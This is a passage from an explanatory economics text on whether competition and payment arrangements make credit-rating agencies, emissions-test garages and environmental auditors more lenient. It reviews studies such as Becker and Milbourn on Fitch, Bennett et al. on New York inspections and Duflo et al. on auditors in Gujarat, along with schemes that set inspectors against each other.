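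In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, while the other half sometimes do. An agency receives an imperfect signal of which kind it is rating, and can report a good rating even if the signal is bad. If the investment then defaults, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore its future ratings.

Suppose an agency's reputation is worth $10 million and it has received a bad signal about an investment that has a 20 per cent chance of default. A false rating has an expected cost of $2 million, so the agency will give one for a fee of $3 million. If the chance of default were 40 per cent, the expected cost would be $4 million and the agency would refuse. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when agencies are less likely to be found out.

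Some investors understand the agencies' incentives, while others take ratings at face value. The trusting ones might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments perform. Competition harms them even if every agency reports its signal truthfully. Suppose each agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good rating 20 per cent of the time. With two, at least one of them gives it a good rating 36 per cent of the time, and the issuer (the firm selling the investment) can publish that rating and leave out the other. Unlike sophisticated investors, trusting ones won't wonder why there is only one rating.

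Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of assumptions, two agencies produce a smaller total gain from investment than one, because the harm from shopping often outweighs the benefit of a second rating. If investors saw both ratings, the second would help them, since both agencies would wrongly approve a bad investment only 4 per cent of the time. In a version with two periods, where an agency's reputation is worth the fees it can still earn, two agencies always produce a smaller gain than one.

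The paper does not show that rating agencies always lie more when they have a rival. A second good rating persuades investors less than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for a good rating than a monopolist can. A monopolist therefore gains more by inflating ratings, but it probably also has more to lose, so the overall effect of competition on honesty is unclear. The paper's case against competition depends mainly on issuers being able to hide bad ratings from investors who don't ask about them.

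A fee paid in advance would solve only part of the problem. The agency would no longer need to please the issuer to be paid for that rating, but the issuer could still hide the rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want issuers to disclose every rating they have requested. They add that agencies paid regardless of the result might put less effort into their work, so regulators may need to check their methods.

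### A reputation for leniency

An evaluator may want future clients to think it lenient, even if none of them has offered it anything. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's, said the agency had set out to replace a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'" (quoted in Bouvard and Levy, 2013, *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*).

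In their model, sellers have either good products, worth 1 to buyers, or bad ones, worth nothing. The certifier always passes good products but catches only some of the bad ones. It charges a fixed fee in advance, so it earns the same whether a product passes or fails. Sellers with good products prefer an accurate certifier, because buyers will pay more for its certificate. Sellers with bad products want a certificate that buyers respect, but they also want a reasonable chance of getting it.

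The table below shows how many of 100 sellers apply if 40 have good products and the fee is 0.2. It assumes that the lowest price a seller would accept for a good product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Share of bad products the certifier is expected to catch | Sellers with good products who apply | Sellers with bad products who apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
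| 70% | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| 78% | 28 | 13 | 41 |

Better detection always attracts more good products, but raising the detection rate from 70 to 78 per cent drives away more than half of the bad ones. A certifier known for catching 78 per cent of bad products could therefore attract more clients by becoming less accurate. Buyers, and sellers of good products, would lose a useful test, even though nobody had paid for a false result.

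Competition can correct this if each seller may use only one certifier. Sellers with good products choose the more accurate one. Sellers with bad products follow, because a certificate is worthless if no good product carries it. A certifier that becomes too lenient may then lose all its business to a more accurate rival. But the prospect of losing the market also makes a good reputation less valuable, so a certifier that buyers already consider inaccurate may put less effort into improving.

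If sellers can use both certifiers, and a second certificate is cheap enough, every applicant will get both. The certifiers then share clients instead of competing for them. Two certifiers that each independently catch half of the bad products will together catch three-quarters, which may discourage some sellers from applying. Each certifier can win them back by being more lenient. Bouvard and Levy find that this strengthens the temptation to reduce accuracy beyond its level under monopoly, although buyers gain a second opinion. The journal version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, says more cautiously that the problem "may expand" when sellers hold several certificates.

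This result does not cover the shopping that worries Bolton and colleagues, because sellers in Bouvard and Levy's model cannot secretly apply for a certificate and hide a failure. It also assumes fixed fees, whereas a certifier that could charge more as its reputation improved might prefer a smaller number of good clients.

### If buyers demand more than one report

Strausz assumes that each producer uses at most one certifier. Suppose instead that buyers trust a product only if two particular certifiers have both approved it, and each charges 0.125. The total price is still 0.25, so the same producers apply. Each certifier expects to earn 0.0625 per period, the same as if the two had split the market.

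But a dishonest producer now has to bribe both. He will still pay no more than 0.75 in total, which is worth 0.375 to the certifiers after the loss in transfer. If they share it equally, each gets 0.1875, or three times its expected fees per period. The required δ is therefore 0.75, as it was for a single certifier, rather than 0.86. An unequal split would not help the producer, because the certifier with the smaller share would refuse. Requiring four certifiers would give the same result if the total price stayed at 0.25, though in practice every additional test costs money.

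The producer must not be able to choose which two reports buyers see. In the brake example, two named laboratories would both pass a bad product with probability 0.04. If the carmaker could try five laboratories and show buyers any two passes, the probability would be 0.26, higher than with a single laboratory that the carmaker could not replace.

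## What does the evidence from credit ratings and vehicle inspections show?

A company that sells bonds in the United States cannot easily hide a bad credit rating, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate almost every corporate bond sold to the public there, whether or not the company pays them. If shopping for favorable ratings were the only danger of evaluators competing for clients, a third agency should do little harm in this market. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings as a third agency, Fitch, grew.

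### Ratings after Fitch grew

Fitch was founded in 1913 but became a serious rival only after new managers took over in 1989 and a series of mergers followed. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely across industries. Its average share of real estate ratings rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, while in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent.

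Becker and Milbourn measured competition by Fitch's share of the ratings in each industry and year. They calculated this share from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006, then looked at the ratings that the two older agencies gave.

These ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger share. Ratings move in steps, such as from A− to A. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average company's rating was 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to raising one company in five by a step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the effect fell to one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

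Ratings also became a poorer guide to bond yields, the returns that investors demand for lending. Safer companies can borrow at lower yields, so if ratings are informative, better ratings should go with lower yields. Becker and Milbourn found that this link was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had 31 per cent of ratings than in those where it had 13 per cent. For example, if a rating one step better went with a yield 0.30 percentage points lower where Fitch had the smaller share, it would go with a yield about 0.20 points lower where Fitch had the larger share.

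Finally, ratings predicted default, or failure to repay, less well. The table shows how much more often companies with speculative ratings defaulted within three years than companies with investment-grade ratings, which are the safer category:

| Competition from Fitch | Default rate of speculative-grade companies, as a multiple of the investment-grade rate |
|---|---|
| Low (13 per cent of ratings) | 7.7 |
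| Median | 4.7 |
| High (31 per cent of ratings) | 2.2 |

The drop from 7.7 to 2.2 probably overstates the effect. The estimates behind it imply that the default rate of speculative-grade companies fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 per cent, while the investment-grade rate rose only from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Most of the change therefore comes from risky companies defaulting less often, which inflated ratings would not explain. The comparison does not adjust for the year, and Fitch was largest in the later years, when conditions may have been easier for risky companies.

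After adjusting for year, industry and the company's accounts, Becker and Milbourn still find that the link between ratings and default was almost two-thirds weaker when competition was high. When they also let this link differ between years and industries, the estimated effect of competition is about half as large and much less certain. The sample has fewer than 200 defaults, too few to draw very fine distinctions.

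### Why the older agencies might have become more lenient

Ratings shopping is unlikely to explain these results. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95 per cent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so companies could not avoid their ratings by adding one from Fitch. Companies also tended to turn to Fitch when the older agencies had rated them poorly, which would make ratings look lower where Fitch was active.

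Becker and Milbourn think it is more likely that the older agencies had less to lose by being lenient, like certifiers that share a market in Strausz's model. Feedback on ratings is also slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or even 20 years before the final repayment is due.

A change to an important bond index in July 2005 gave companies another reason to want a third rating. Lehman Brothers had classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so one poor rating was enough to classify it as speculative. The index then switched to the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Suppose each agency wrongly gives a weak bond an investment-grade rating with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent. The switch raises the chance that the index misclassifies the bond from 0.04 to about 0.10, even though all three ratings are public.

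None of this shows that anyone paid for a false rating. Companies pay rating fees openly, and in 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value for most transactions, or about $212,000 on a $500 million bond. Becker and Milbourn do not think the agencies deliberately deceived investors. They suggest that quality slipped a little as competition grew, which could happen if analysts gave clients the benefit of the doubt more often. Their data could not distinguish such leniency from secret deals.

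### Did Fitch cause the change?

Fitch did not choose its industries at random. Hotels, for example, might have been becoming safer borrowers in ways their accounts didn't yet show, while also issuing bonds that Fitch wanted to rate. Fitch's share and the older agencies' ratings would then have risen together, even if neither affected the other.

Becker and Milbourn found almost no relation between Fitch's market share in an industry and the industry's profits, its debt or the number of ratings it needed. Accounting data also predicted default just as well where Fitch's share was large, so Fitch had not simply moved into industries that were hard to judge.

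Becker and Milbourn then repeated the test on rating levels, using Fitch's predicted share of each industry instead of its actual share. They drew a straight line from Fitch's share in 1995 to about 35 per cent in 2006, so they predicted that Fitch would gain 30 points in an industry where it started at 5 per cent, but only five points where it started at 30 per cent. Events after 1995 could not have influenced these predictions. The estimated effect was larger than before, although they advise against relying on its exact size. The method would still mislead if the industries where Fitch started small also differed in some other way that later raised their ratings.

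Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, find no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry features that could affect both. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) explain in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* that the effect Becker and Milbourn originally found disappears once these industry features are controlled for and regulated firms are excluded. In the late 1990s, Fitch already had about 30 per cent of ratings in finance and utilities, two heavily regulated industries. Financial firms alone probably don't account for the disagreement, because Becker and Milbourn found a slightly larger effect on bond ratings when they excluded these firms.

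This casts serious doubt on the claim that Fitch's growth raised American ratings. Bae and colleagues' finding is about the level of ratings, so it does not directly contradict the finding that ratings became less closely linked to yields and defaults, but unobserved changes in industries could have weakened those links too. Neither paper finds that competition made ratings stricter, which is what the regulators who wanted more agencies had hoped for.

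### Companies outside the United States

Other countries offer more variation in competition, because the global agencies face strong local rivals in some and hardly any in others. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) studied S&P's ratings of non-financial companies in 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016. Ratings fell after S&P's share of a region grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in its share predicted a fall of 0.64 steps in the United States and 1.34 steps in the other markets.

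S&P's share rose over these years while ratings fell in most places, so the two trends could have separate causes. Japan provides a better test. In 2007 the American regulator recognised the Japan Credit Rating Agency under a 2006 law that was passed for reasons unrelated to Japanese ratings. The global agencies lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to their ratings of companies elsewhere in the region. This supports Becker and Milbourn's explanation, but it is a single event, and the financial crisis that soon followed may have affected the countries differently.

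An agency with few rivals may be harder to influence and still serve borrowers badly, because stricter ratings are not always more accurate. Hung and colleagues found no increase in default rates that would justify the long decline in ratings. When S&P's share was high, it upgraded newly rated companies nearly twice as often over the next three years and downgraded them about half as often, so its first ratings may have been too cautious. Companies with unexpectedly low ratings went on to borrow less.

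Vu and colleagues describe similar results from Canada, where Bae and others (2019) found that the smaller agency, DBRS, gave more favourable and less informative ratings as it lost ground to S&P.

### Complex securities and insurers

The evidence of inflation is more consistent for structured products, securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. Shopping for ratings is much easier with these products because the issuer can prevent an agency from rating them by withholding information about the loans, whereas an agency can rate an ordinary company from its published accounts. According to Vu and colleagues, Cohen and Manuszak (2013) found that Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings of structured products in response to competition from Fitch, although the effect faded over time. Flynn and Ghent (2018) found that both the large agencies and a new entrant, DBRS, loosened their standards.

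A laboratory experiment by Rabanal and Rud (2018) gave a different result. They built a market with the main features of Bolton and colleagues' model, in which two agencies do more harm than one. Vu and colleagues report that agencies had less incentive to inflate ratings when they competed, partly because they earned lower fees and so gained less from each inflated rating. The competitive market also had fewer trusting buyers. The experiment can't reproduce reputations built over decades, but it shows that lower fees for good ratings can offset the pressure to win clients.

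Competition may also have made the ratings of insurance companies more informative. Becker and Milbourn cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), who found this effect when S&P entered a market that another agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. Vu and colleagues describe the 2012 version as showing that competition encouraged S&P to invest in quality to gain market share. Perhaps the sounder insurers wanted a second rating from a demanding agency to set them apart from weaker ones, much as sellers of good products prefer an accurate certifier in Bouvard and Levy's model. Doherty and colleagues' result depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been, so it is less direct evidence than a comparison with actual defaults.

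### What happened when governments were the clients

Vu and colleagues' study covers ratings of 132 governments by S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS between 2000 and 2016. When Fitch's market share in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were on average 1.6 steps higher and S&P's one step higher. These effects are much larger than those for American companies. When DBRS gained market share, however, the larger agencies' ratings fell.

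Governments pay about the same fees as companies, so the source of the money does not explain why the agencies responded differently to Fitch and DBRS. Winning a government as a client also brings in other clients, since an agency normally rates a country's companies only after its government. Between 2000 and 2018, S&P rated 24 governments for the first time and then gave first ratings to 141 banks and companies in those countries. The prospect of this extra business gave all the agencies a reason to please governments, whichever rival they faced.

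The number of ratings may matter more. DBRS mostly added a fourth rating to highly rated countries that already had three, and its ratings averaged 0.3 steps higher than the others. Investors could easily see that it was the most generous. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies became stricter to undermine DBRS's credibility, whereas they saw Fitch as a competitor that could take their clients. This would explain why they responded differently to DBRS and Fitch, but DBRS also grew during the European debt crisis, when the larger agencies were cutting governments' ratings for other reasons.

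Financial markets follow government ratings closely, and investors can see when agencies disagree. But governments rarely default, so investors may wait many years to learn which agency was right. One generous rating can be very valuable to a government. At one point DBRS was the only one of the four agencies to rate Portugal as investment grade. Its rating let banks use Portuguese bonds as collateral at the European Central Bank (ECB) and let the ECB buy those bonds. DBRS may simply have judged Portugal correctly, but stricter ratings from other agencies matter less when a government needs only one good rating.

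Two other results bear on whether payment influenced the ratings. The agencies responded more strongly to Fitch in ratings that governments had requested and paid for than in those published unasked. This suggests that the wish to keep clients mattered, although governments that pay for ratings may differ from those that don't. The effect of competition also weakened after Europe and the United States began tightening regulation of the agencies in 2010. Neither result is evidence of secret payments, since an ordinary fee gives an agency enough reason to keep a government happy.

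### Testing cars in New York

Drivers in New York State can shop more freely than companies or governments, because any licensed garage can pass their car and one pass is enough. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks. The average facility had 1.6 rivals within that distance.

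About 93 per cent of cars passed inspection. Each additional rival inspection station raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. This is equivalent to passing roughly one more of every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate continued to rise up to about the sixth rival.

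Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby.

The design of the test provides a further check. An inspector connects a device to the car's computer, which stores fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. Cars from 1996 to 2000 can pass with two indicators unset, while later models can have only one, so the trick works more easily on the older cars. The effect of an additional rival varied as follows:

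| Cars or facilities | Change in pass rate for each additional rival |
|---|---|
| All | Up 0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | Up 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | Almost none |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| Established facilities | Up 0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | Up 0.29 points |

This pattern is hard to explain without some cheating. Better mechanics would help newer cars too, and a rival two blocks away should not change the result of an honest test on an old car. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to change garages when they had alternatives, so garages had less reason to please them.

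Bennett and colleagues still caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. The effect of nearby rivals is also small compared with other researchers' estimates of total cheating. Studies of older exhaust-pipe tests in California, Mexico and New York suggest that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that removing every rival within 0.2 miles would have added about 39,000 failed tests over the four years to the roughly 2 million that did fail. They consider this figure conservative, since many drivers will travel further than two blocks for a pass.

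### Losing a customer, and winning the first ones

Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Garages with more rivals were more likely to lose the customers they failed. A failed test can bring in repair work, but the owner may have the repairs done elsewhere or try another garage, hoping for a pass.

A garage that fails a car can lose more in future repair business than in test fees. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs $2,200 a year, about half of which would be gross profit. If passing the car raises the chance of keeping that customer by five percentage points, the pass is worth about $55 a year to the garage. The test fee was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere.

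New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. With no rivals nearby, a new garage had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established one. Its pass rate rose faster with each additional rival, but it became more lenient than an established garage only when it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles. Only about 6 per cent of all facilities had that many. These estimates support a narrower claim than Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead a "race to the bottom".

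### What fixed prices may do

New York sets the price of a test, so a new garage cannot attract customers by charging less. It can offer shorter queues or a friendlier waiting room, but the owner of an old car cares most about the result. Fixed prices may therefore push garages to compete by being lenient.

If garages could set their own prices, an honest one might survive by offering cheap tests to drivers with clean cars. But drivers with dirty cars would still look for a lenient garage, and might pay more to use it. Lower fees would also make a testing licence less valuable, so garages would have less to lose if inspectors caught them cheating. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the boundary between the two price zones and found no clear difference in the effect of competition. Since the state fixed the price on both sides, this doesn't show what would happen if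 garages set their own.

### Leniency without a bribe

A garage may pass a car that pollutes too much without ever discussing it with the driver, because both know that the driver wants a pass and the garage wants the driver to come back. Repeat business is a benefit the driver gives the garage, so the false pass has much the same effect as one bought with cash. But it is harder to detect, because an honest inspector has no offer to report and the police have no payment to trace.

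Bennett and colleagues give several reasons to think that most of the cheating in New York took this form. Garages pay almost all inspectors by the hour, so the inspectors have little direct financial interest in the result. Earlier undercover operations found relatively few bribes to individual inspectors. Other research found that when inspectors changed jobs, their pass rates moved towards those of their new employer, which suggests that leniency is mainly the garage's policy.

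Bribes may be rare because garages compete. Suppose the inspector at a town's only garage would falsify a test for $50. The driver of a polluting car might pay it. If a second garage opens and passes doubtful cars to win customers, the driver can get the same result for the $11 test fee. Bribery would then fall while false passes rose, and a regulator who counted only bribes would conclude that competition had made inspections more honest.

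The New York data can't test this directly, because they record inspection results rather than payments. Investigators could test it by sending undercover drivers to isolated garages and to garages with many rivals, in cars that should fail inspection. They could then record how often each kind of garage passed the cars and whether anyone asked for money.

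## Does it help if evaluators check each other, or if an outsider chooses and pays them?

A New York garage that passes a polluting car has little to fear from a competing garage, which never sees the test and might have passed the car too. The state could change this by having two garages test the same car and rewarding either one for exposing the other. It could also choose the garage and pay it for the test.

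### Setting two inspectors against each other

A regulator with only one inspector can try to outbid the briber. The heater firm would pay up to $1 million to hide its fault, so the inspector would need a reward of at least $1 million for reporting it. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996). In their model, the principal gains exactly what the agent loses when the truth comes out, so a reward this large leaves her with nothing. The scheme is also wasteful if some inspectors are honest, because the regulator can't tell which ones are and has to reward them too. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), they weigh this expense against the damage from letting dishonest auditors take bribes.

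Harsher penalties for the firm don't solve the problem, because punishing a manager more severely also raises the bribe he may offer, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. If the heater firm faced a fine of $500,000 on top of the recall, it would pay up to $1.5 million for silence. The 1993 model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The 1996 model instead assumes that every inspector would take a large enough bribe.

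Suppose the regulator sends two such inspectors at the same time, and both find proof of the fault. The firm offers each a bribe *b* to report that the heater is safe. If only one accepts, the other can prove the lie and collects a reward *w* from the regulator, while the liar suffers a penalty *P*, such as a prison sentence. If both report the fault, neither gets a reward. The table gives the first inspector's gain, then the second's:

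| | Second inspector reports the fault | Second inspector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector reports the fault | 0, 0 | *w*, *b* − *P* |
| First inspector stays silent | *b* − *P*, *w* | *b*, *b* |

The firm can offer each inspector at most $500,000, half of what the secret is worth to it. Suppose the reward *w* is $600,000 and the penalty *P* is as bad as losing $700,000. An inspector who expects the other to stay silent gets $600,000 by reporting the fault and $500,000 by hiding it. An inspector who expects the other to report gets nothing by reporting too, but loses the equivalent of $200,000 by hiding the fault. Both therefore report it, whatever they expect of each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both inspectors would be richer if both took the bribe.

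To keep both inspectors silent, the firm would have to pay each at least *w*. The total is at least 2*w*, or $1.2 million, which is more than the recall would cost. Besley and Prat's newspapers demand large bribes for the same reason, except that their reward is the audience for an exclusive story. But a regulator can choose the size of the reward, and never has to pay it if both inspectors tell the truth. Any reward above $500,000 would make the bribes cost the heater firm more than the recall. If bribes lost half their value in the transfer, a reward above $250,000 would be enough.

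The reward also has an upper limit. If it were more than the $1 million that the secret is worth, the firm might gain by conspiring with an inspector to expose its own fault and share the reward.

### When a second inspector is too expensive

Kofman and Lawarrée think such schemes are rare mainly because inspecting everything twice is expensive. They therefore ask whether the regulator could send a second inspector only some of the time, after the first has reported no fault. In their model, a severe penalty can't by itself make up for a small chance of a second visit, because if every inspector takes the bribe, nobody ever faces the penalty.

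The answer turns on whether the inspectors know who came first. Suppose a second inspector follows half of the time, the reward is $850,000 and the penalty is as bad as losing $2.2 million:

| How often the regulator tells the second inspector that he is second | What the inspectors demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | About $283,000 each, when the firm can afford $667,000 | The firm can buy silence |
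| Always | Almost nothing for the first and $850,000 for the second | The firm can buy silence |
| Half of the time | About $610,000 for one who doesn't know his position, when the firm can afford $600,000 | The first inspector reports the fault |

An inspector who knows he is second also knows that the first one lied, so he can claim the full reward and won't accept less from the firm. If the first inspector is sure the firm will pay this, he has nothing to fear and accepts a tiny bribe. If the regulator only sometimes tells the second inspector that he is second, the firm doesn't know whether he has been told. A bribe the firm can afford will sometimes be refused, so the first inspector demands more to cover the risk of punishment.

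Kofman and Lawarrée suggest using this method at the US Internal Revenue Service, where staff cannot legally show tax returns to outside auditors. But the required penalty is very large, and the firm in the example comes within $10,000 of affording the bribe, so a small mistake about what the secret is worth would make the scheme fail.

### How inspectors can defeat the scheme

The scheme assumes that the two inspectors can't make a deal with each other. If they could make a binding agreement to stay silent, each would prefer a $10,000 bribe to reporting, since they get nothing when both report. The total cost of bribing them would fall from $1.2 million to almost zero.

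No court would enforce such a deal, but inspectors who often work together may not need a court. Suppose the same two inspect a new faulty product each month. Each stays silent as long as the other does, and if one talks, both report honestly from then on. If income next month is worth 0.9 times as much as income today, a monthly bribe of $60,000 is worth $600,000 today, the same as a single reward for talking. The bribe needed to keep them silent each month is then a tenth of what it was when they met only once.

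They may still not trust each other enough to try. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* argues that cooperation can be possible in theory but too risky to expect, depending partly on how badly someone fares when their partner doesn't cooperate. In the example, an inspector who thinks his partner is as likely to talk as to stay silent would want about $118,000 a month, nearly twice as much as before, but the heater firm could easily afford it.

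A regulator can make such arrangements harder by choosing each pair at random from a large pool, so that the same two inspectors rarely meet. Kofman and Lawarrée consider this reasonable for a government or a large company. It would be much less effective in a specialised field with only three laboratories.

False accusations are a danger even if the inspectors never meet. Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors need verifiable evidence, such as a heater that caught fire in a test, so they can't frame an innocent firm. But evaluators often give opinions too, such as that a design is risky.

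If an inspector needs only an opinion to claim the reward, the scheme harms honest firms. Suppose the heater is safe and the regulator believes whichever inspector reports a fault. An inspector who invents a fault gets $600,000 if the other reports truthfully, and the truthful one suffers the penalty. Each inspector therefore does better by accusing the firm, whatever the other does. The firm would have to pay both of them $600,000 to get honest reports.

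Mistakes also cause trouble. If each inspector independently misses one fault in ten, the two will disagree about 18 per cent of faulty products, and the regulator will punish someone who didn't lie. Honest inspectors could avoid this by comparing notes before they report, but dishonest ones could use the same conversation to agree on a lie.

### Dividing a regulator's powers

A government can let each of two officials see only part of what they oversee, instead of having both examine everything. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study regulators who are all willing to take bribes. They find that dividing tasks between them can limit the harm each can do and make collusion easier to prevent.

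In an example with invented numbers, an electricity company may have low fuel costs, low maintenance costs or both. Hiding one of these from the government lets it keep $30 million in extra profit, and hiding both lets it keep $100 million. A single regulator who knows that both costs are low can demand up to $100 million to stay silent.

Now suppose one regulator knows only the fuel costs and another only the maintenance costs. Each regulator's silence is worth $70 million to the company if the other fact is hidden too, and $30 million otherwise, but neither regulator can tell which. A regulator who wants to be sure the company will accept can therefore ask for only $30 million. The two can expect at most $60 million between them, so the government can outbid the company with smaller rewards.

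Separation also has drawbacks. In a related model from Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), a firm with two regulators keeps less profit from its private information than a firm with one, but resources also go to less efficient uses. Separation also prevents inspectors from checking each other. If only one inspector tests the heater's thermostat, the firm can hide a fault by bribing that inspector alone. Dividing the work therefore makes most sense when the full set of facts is worth much more to the briber than its parts. If any one fact would expose the firm, it is better for two inspectors to know it.

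### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

These models assume that the regulator hires the inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories hired their own auditors. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

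The regulator could punish an inaccurate report by withdrawing the auditor's licence and cancelling its reports on other plants, but it barely reviewed the audits because it didn't believe them. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

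Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the plants, 233 in all, for the new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
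|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks | None until the end of the study, and then only for research | 20 per cent of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges carried out the back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove that an auditor had lied. But differences from this cause should go in both directions, and under the usual system the auditors' readings were on average much too low.

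Under the old system, evaluators falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit in 29 per cent of cases. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked less suspicious than a very low number. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, such as closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity.

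According to an earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), 15 of the 34 auditors worked under both systems at once in 2010. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under the two systems, so it didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Some false reports may have come from laziness, as with the German laboratory that tested for mad cow disease. An auditor who skips a measurement still has to report a number, and one just below the limit is a safe choice. But the 2012 version found that false reports were most common for the pollutants most likely to lead to a penalty, which suggests that auditors were also protecting their clients.

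Adding government inspections was less effective. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for a development research organisation, Duflo and colleagues describe a second experiment that doubled inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not clearly fall.

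### Which part of the reform worked?

Plants in the new system got all of its parts at once, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Because auditors were assigned at random, a plant couldn't replace an honest one. Higher fees gave auditors more to lose if the regulator withdrew their licences, and back-checks made lies easier to detect. Duflo and colleagues also find that bonuses in the second year improved reporting further, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because the bonuses weren't given to a random subset of auditors.

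A model in the 2012 version helps explain why one part might fail without another. An auditor that lies risks its future business but gains a reputation for leniency. Suppose its future business is worth 200,000 rupees, of which 30,000 depends on this reputation. If the chance of getting caught is 2 per cent, lying costs the auditor an average of 4,000 rupees in lost business and brings in 30,000, so it would charge 26,000 rupees less for a false report than for a true one.

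Random assignment removes the value of a lenient reputation, provided auditors expect it to last, and leaves future business worth 170,000 rupees. The extra payment that an auditor would need for a false report then varies as follows:

| | 2 per cent chance of getting caught | 20 per cent chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses the auditor | −26,000 rupees | 10,000 rupees |
| Random assignment | 3,400 rupees | 34,000 rupees |

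If an honest report would cost the plant 30,000 rupees in fines, it would be willing to pay for a false one under either reform alone, but not under both together. So paying auditors from a pool doesn't fully protect against bribery. The plant can still offer money secretly, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their experiment made this impossible.

### Is it worse to choose an auditor or to pay one?

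*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* uses laboratory experiments, which can change one rule at a time, to study audits of how responsibly suppliers behave, for example towards their workers. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence suggested bad practices. When the supplier paid the auditors but did not choose them, the auditors were no more lenient than usual.

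The auditors a supplier had chosen seem to have been returning a favour, although the supplier had asked for nothing. They were not more likely to believe its practices were good. The experiment suggests that a regulator might not need a central pool if it took the choice of auditor away from the supplier. But this depends on automatic payment. If a real supplier could delay the fee or dispute the bill, it would keep some of its influence.

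In financial auditing, the obvious alternative is to let investors choose the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who hired and fired the auditor in experimental markets. They measured violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible with real audits. Violations were less common when investors rather than managers had this power.

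Real investors may use this power less well. A company can have thousands of shareholders, few of whom have time to compare auditors, so they may approve the one that management recommends. Someone who plans to sell their shares next week may also prefer flattering accounts to accurate ones.

### Ratings that investors pay for

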